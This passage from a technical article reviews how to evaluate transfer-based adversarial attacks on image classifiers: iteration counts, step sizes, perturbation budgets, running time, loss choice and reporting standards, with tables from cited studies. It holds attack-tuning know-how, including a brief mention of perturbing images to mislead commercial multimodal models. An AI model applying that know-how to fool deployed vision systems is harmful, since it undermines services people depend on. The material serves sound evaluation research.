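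Running 50 iterations instead of 10 raised success by an average of 6.9 points on the undefended networks. On the defended networks, success rose at first and then fell. The realised perturbation size can't explain the difference, because both groups received identical images. The later steps must have moved the images in a direction that helped against the undefended networks and hurt against the defended ones.

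The best step size also differed, with larger steps doing better on the undefended networks and smaller ones on the defended networks. The team suggests that an undefended target's loss surface is much like the source model's, so even a coarse search finds a useful point, whereas a defended target's surface is less similar and only fine steps find a good one. They did not measure this similarity. No single choice of α and T was best for both groups, which is awkward for an attacker.

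The fall disappeared when the attack set a random tenth of the pixels to zero before computing each gradient. Its success on the defended networks was then 15.5 points higher after 200 iterations than after 10.

The same paper also shows how unequal iteration counts can exaggerate a new method's advantage. Its main comparison runs the pixel-dropping attack for 50 iterations and the older combined attack for 10. With Inception v3 as the source, the new attack averages 72.6% on the three undefended networks and the old one 58.3%, a lead of 14.3 points. In the sweep, the 40 extra iterations added about 7 points on such targets, so perhaps half of the lead comes from the longer run.

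### Iterations or minutes

Two attacks' transfer curves can cross as iterations increase. Zhao and colleagues found that NI-FGSM transfers better than MI-FGSM only at the beginning of a run, so a comparison after a few steps would rank them differently from one after 50. NI-FGSM looks ahead along the sum of all past gradients, while PI-FGSM looks ahead along only the latest one. Transfer got worse as the team increased the number of past gradients in the look-ahead from 1 to 100.

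Even when two iteration curves never cross, the ranking can reverse if the attacks are compared at equal running time, because some take longer per iteration. Suya and colleagues ran 11 attacks against DenseNet-201, each trying to make it give a chosen wrong label, and tested the images after every iteration. MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing, was still slightly behind SMI-FGSM at 100 iterations. SMI-FGSM steadies the gradient across regions of the image instead of across iterations. But MIDI-FGSM takes about half as long per iteration, and it came out ahead when every attack had 30 minutes per batch of images.

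Let S₁(n) and S₂(n) be the two attacks' success rates after n iterations, and c₁ and c₂ the seconds each needs per iteration. An attacker with B seconds should compare

$$S_1(B/c_1) \quad \text{with} \quad S_2(B/c_2)$$

A comparison at equal iterations sets S₁(n) against S₂(n), the two attacks' success rates after n iterations. Switching to equal time helps the faster attack only if its success rate is still rising with more iterations. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% once it had enough iterations, and it reached that level in less time than the slower Admix needed for 40 iterations. If an attack's success rate has already peaked, running it for longer would lower that rate.

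Suya and colleagues therefore argue that papers should compare attacks at equal running time. They say that a fixed number of iterations is arbitrary and that real attackers want the highest success rate their resources allow. They acknowledge the drawback that running time depends on the hardware. The number of gradients per image is easier to reproduce and would show the largest differences in computation, such as the one between LI-Boost and MI-FGSM, but it leaves out everything else an attack computes.

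Gradient counts also explain a reversal that Zhao and colleagues found among attacks that average over altered copies of the image. VT, which adds random noise to the copies, had beaten the older random-resizing attack, DI, in comparisons that gave VT 20 copies per step and DI only one. With Inception v3 as the source and ResNet-50 as the target, VT's rate in that setup was 68.6% and DI's was 65.4%. Giving DI 20 copies as well raised its rate to 76.5%. At equal numbers of copies, the two oldest of the five attacks the team tested, DI and a similar one that shifts the image, did best.

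### Where an attacker should stop

An attacker without access to the target can't see its success curve, and success on the source model is a poor guide to it. In Suya and colleagues' runs, success on the source models reached 100% almost at once, when few of the images transferred. Stopping there would have missed most of the transfer that later iterations produced.

The source loss is a better guide to transfer in some settings than in others. A targeted attack lowers its loss, which measures distance from the chosen label. In the targeted test on DenseNet-201, success on the target stopped improving somewhere between 500 and 750 seconds, and the source loss kept falling slightly afterward. An attacker who waited for the loss to settle would have lost little besides time. The same rule would have failed in the untargeted test on an adversarially trained Inception v3, because transfer peaked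 at about ten iterations while the source loss kept rising until the end of the run.

Published advice on how many iterations to run therefore conflicts. Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until success levels off. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same team's study, recommends stopping momentum attacks early. Each recommendation fits the curves behind it, since most of Suya and colleagues' examples are targeted, while the early-stopping advice comes from untargeted momentum attacks. Both teams agree that a ten-iteration result can mislead, and Zhao and colleagues ask researchers to publish transfer rates at every iteration count so readers can see whether an attack has yet to converge or has begun to overfit. An attacker can also choose T by testing on a few stand-in models, as Liang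 and Pun did, but may tune it too closely to those models.

### A tie at 16 that breaks at 8

Budget curves can also cross. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of targeted attack at budgets of 8 and 16. The first iteratively changes the picture for 160 steps of size 2, takes ten more steps that push the source model's internal features towards the chosen label, and averages the images from those ten steps. The second, TTP, trains a generator network for each label, which produces a perturbation for any picture in a single pass.

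The table shows the share of images that each target model classified as the chosen label, averaged over ten labels, with ResNet-50 as the source model. The iterative attack here uses the logit loss, which raises the chosen label's raw score.

| Target model | Iterative, ε = 8 | Generator, ε = 8 | Iterative, ε = 16 | Generator, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 44.8% | 38.6% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
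| VGG-16 | 44.4% | 44.2% | 75.2% | 75.4% |
| Inception v3 | 2.7% | 5.7% | 23.2% | 39.8% |
| Average | 30.6% | 29.5% | 59.1% | 64.9% |

On DenseNet-121, the generator and the iterative attack tie at a budget of 16, and the iterative attack leads by six points at 8. On VGG-16, they tie at both budgets. On Inception v3, the generator leads at both, but its lead shrinks from nearly 17 points at 16 to 3 at 8. On average, the generator therefore leads clearly at 16, and the iterative attack leads very slightly at 8.

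The reversal is more convincing with the strongest iterative attack in the comparison, which also suppresses the source model's other high-scoring labels. At a budget of 16, its success rate is 60.9%, below the generator's 64.9%. At a budget of 8, it leads with 33.0% against 29.5%. If both success rates grew linearly between the two budgets, the curves would cross at about 12.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the generators' losses at small budgets to their perturbations, which tend to contain recognisable features of the chosen label. A small budget leaves little room for these features. A second generator in the test, which handles all ten labels at once, had a success rate of 51.5% at a budget of 16 and 6.3% at 8. Zhao and colleagues saw a related weakness in their untargeted tests, where TTP did much worse than two other generators, particularly at small budgets.

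For generators, transfer depends on the training budget as well as the attack budget. Zhao and colleagues trained one generator with budgets from 4 to 32 and tested each version at 16. Transfer varied by about 25 points with the training budget. A training budget between 8 and 16 worked best at every test budget, including small ones, which is surprising because machine-learning systems usually do best when training and test conditions match. A transfer rate labeled only ε = 16 therefore leaves out the generator's training budget, which also affects the result.

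### When every attack scores 99%

Differences between attacks disappear when all of them succeed nearly every time. The next table lists five attacks from Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, all using ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 16. CDA and GAPF are generators. RFA computes its images on an adversarially trained copy of the source network, and IAA tunes the source network's components for transfer.

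The last column gives the realised perturbation size s. Zhao and colleagues published image quality as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, from which s follows approximately:

$$s \approx 255 \times 10^{-\mathrm{PSNR}/20}$$

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 | ViT | Realised size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 99.0% | 69.8% | 36.9% | 10.2 |
| IAA | 99.5% | 83.9% | 50.2% | 12.1 |
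| RFA (L2-trained source) | 99.1% | 89.2% | 63.1% | 11.2 |
| GAPF | 99.6% | 99.2% | 72.5% | 13.7 |
| CDA | 99.2% | 97.8% | 82.1% | 15.7 |

The attacks' transfer rates are within 0.6 points of each other on DenseNet-121 but 45 points apart on ViT. ViT mislabels 5.3% of these images when clean, so its rates would be slightly above zero even without an attack. The attacks nearly tie on DenseNet-121 because it is easy to fool, and a paper that reported only that model would leave out nearly everything that distinguishes the attacks.

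Attacks with larger perturbations mostly do better in the ViT column, so part of CDA's lead over DI may come from using more of the same budget. But size is not enough by itself, since MI-FGSM fools ViT on only 31.4% of images even though its perturbations, at about 14.6, are larger than all but CDA's. DI's perturbation size of 10.2 is large for 50 steps of ε/T, which tend to cancel, so the sweeps behind these results probably used longer steps with clipping.

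In other studies, too, attacks differ more under harder conditions. Suya and colleagues found that halving the budget to 8 pushed some attacks below 60% on Inception v3, and that the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 points on an adversarially trained target. The ranking of attacks also changes between hard targets. SMIMI-FGSM performed well almost everywhere but worse than two other attacks on a defended Inception-ResNet v2.

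Another way around saturation is to measure how badly the target misclassifies each image. Zhang, Benz and colleagues rank the target model's 1,000 labels by score after the attack and record the position of the correct one. Rank 1 means the attack failed, and rank 1,000 means the correct label has the lowest score. An image with rank r counts as a top-k error for every k below r, so the average rank combines the error rates for top-1, top-5 and every other k into one number.

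They used this rank to compare losses. The gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is p − y, where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. Their relative loss subtracts the average cross-entropy over all K labels:

$$J_{rel}(x, y) = J(x, y) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(x, k)$$

The gradient of the relative loss with respect to the logits is 1/K − y, where K is the number of labels and y is the one-hot vector for the correct label, so it doesn't depend on the current prediction. For a classifier with three labels and logits of 1, 0.2 and −1.2, where the first label is correct, the probabilities are 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. Cross-entropy pushes the logits in the direction (−0.36, 0.29, 0.07), mostly towards the runner-up. The relative loss pushes them in the direction (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33), away from the correct label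 and equally towards the other two. Cross-entropy gets the image across the nearest boundary quickly, but the relative loss eventually takes it further from the correct label.

The table gives results for images computed on ResNet-50 in 20 steps of size 4 at a budget of 16, with momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing. The logit-gap loss comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Loss | DenseNet-121: success | DenseNet-121: average rank | Inception v3: success | Inception v3: average rank |
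|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 98.1% | 78 | 76.8% | 39 |
| Cross-entropy | 99.3% | 221 | 82.4% | 90 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 99.2% | 483 | 83.0% | 142 |

Cross-entropy and its relative version succeed equally often on DenseNet-121, but the relative loss pushes the correct label more than twice as far down the model's ranking. The difference matters when attacking a service that returns several labels, or when using top-5 scoring.

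The difference in average rank matters much less to an attacker who only needs the model's first choice to be wrong. If the tie at 99% hid a real gap in top-1 transfer, the gap should appear on a harder target. But on Inception v3 the relative loss leads cross-entropy by only 0.6 points, although its average rank is again much higher. With plain I-FGSM, success rate and average rank can even favor different losses. On DenseNet-121, the logit-gap loss had the highest success rate of the three, 76.5%, but by far the lowest average rank, 15.

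Zhang, Benz and colleagues recommend the rank as the more reliable measure of untargeted attacks because top-1 success has saturated. But the two metrics measure different things, and an average rank can hide variation between images, since a minority with ranks near 1,000 can raise it considerably.

### Targeted attacks need longer runs

Researchers usually give untargeted attacks 10 to 50 iterations and targeted attacks hundreds. Zhang, Benz and colleagues used 20 for untargeted attacks and 200 for targeted ones. Zeng and colleagues also used 200 for targeted attacks without fine-tuning. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) used 300 iterations at a budget of 16 to make commercial AI models that read images describe a different picture.

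Targeted attacks need longer runs because many directions lead away from the correct label, but only a few lead to one particular label on a model the attacker hasn't seen. Qin and colleagues' targeted I-FGSM was still far below its peak after ten steps, so a ten-step figure understates what that attack can achieve. Suya and colleagues found no standard number of iterations for targeted tests. They started from 40, the number used in the few earlier targeted results they had, and most of their attacks were still improving at that point.

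Running a weak attack for more iterations isn't enough to make it transfer well. In Zhao and colleagues' targeted sweeps, transfer rates for MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM stayed below 3% at every iteration count and fell in long runs, whereas PI-FGSM climbed to an average of 9.4%.

The choice of loss also matters more in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits shrinks towards zero as the source model becomes certain of the target label, so later steps have little gradient to follow. The gradient of the logit loss doesn't shrink. After 200 steps on ResNet-50, Zeng and colleagues measured 44.9% targeted success on DenseNet-121 with cross-entropy and 70.0% with the logit loss. For untargeted attacks on the same pair of networks, the success rates in the previous table differed between losses by no more than about a percentage point.

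Studies can also count successes quite differently. Yuan and colleagues attack models that write captions instead of choosing among 1,000 labels. Another AI model scores how similar the caption of the altered image is to the caption of the attacker's target image, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. A success rate from that test can't be plotted on the same axis as one from ImageNet, even at the same ε and T.

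### What a transfer figure has to state

To interpret a transfer rate, readers need to know the perturbation budget, step size, iteration count, counting method, source model and target model. Each can change the rate by more than the gap between two competing attacks, as the following cases show.

| Setting | A case where it changes the figure |
|---|---|
| Budget ε | Zeng and colleagues' iterative targeted attack, ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121: 44.8% at 8, 78.8% at 16 |
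| Step size α | I-FGSM, ResNet-50 to Inception v3, 20 steps at ε = 16: 15.5% with α = ε/T (Tao and colleagues), 34.8% with α = 4 (Zhang, Benz and colleagues) |
| Iteration count T | Block shuffling, retuned, on ResNet-50: 65.6% at 2 steps, 90.7% at 100 |
| Way of counting | Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative images, model A to model B: 46% of those that fooled A, 51% of all images, 15% by the first count under top-5 scoring |
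| Source model | I-FGSM on Inception v3, 20 steps of 4: 34.8% from ResNet-50, 45.7% from DenseNet-121 |
| Target model | DI on ResNet-50, ε = 16: 99.0% on DenseNet-121, 36.9% on ViT |

The two rates in the step-size row come from different copies of the networks, so step size may not explain all of the difference. The comparison is still useful because the attack, the pair of architectures, ε and T all match, and the two papers would appear to contradict each other if either omitted α.

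The definition of a target model has to include any preprocessing applied to a picture before it reaches the network. Deployed classifiers often shrink and crop their inputs, which can damage a perturbation. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, tested the same I-FGSM images with and without each target's standard preprocessing. Average accuracy was 87.79% with it and 86.16% without it. (The paper reports accuracy instead of a success rate so that others can add a network later without drawing a new filtered sample.) Without preprocessing, the targets misclassified only about 14% of the images, and preprocessing removed roughly an eighth of those errors.

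Their benchmark also shows the effect of changing several settings together. It used ResNet-50 as the source, a budget of 8, 100 steps of size 1, and ten networks, including recent ones such as ConvNeXt and several transformers. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the basic iterative attack (I-FGSM) from ResNet-50 at a budget of 16 fooled DenseNet-121 on 79.6% of images and ViT on 21.2%. A reader who saw only "I-FGSM from ResNet-50" could mistake the benchmark's 14% and Zhao and colleagues' 80% for conflicting measurements of the same thing.
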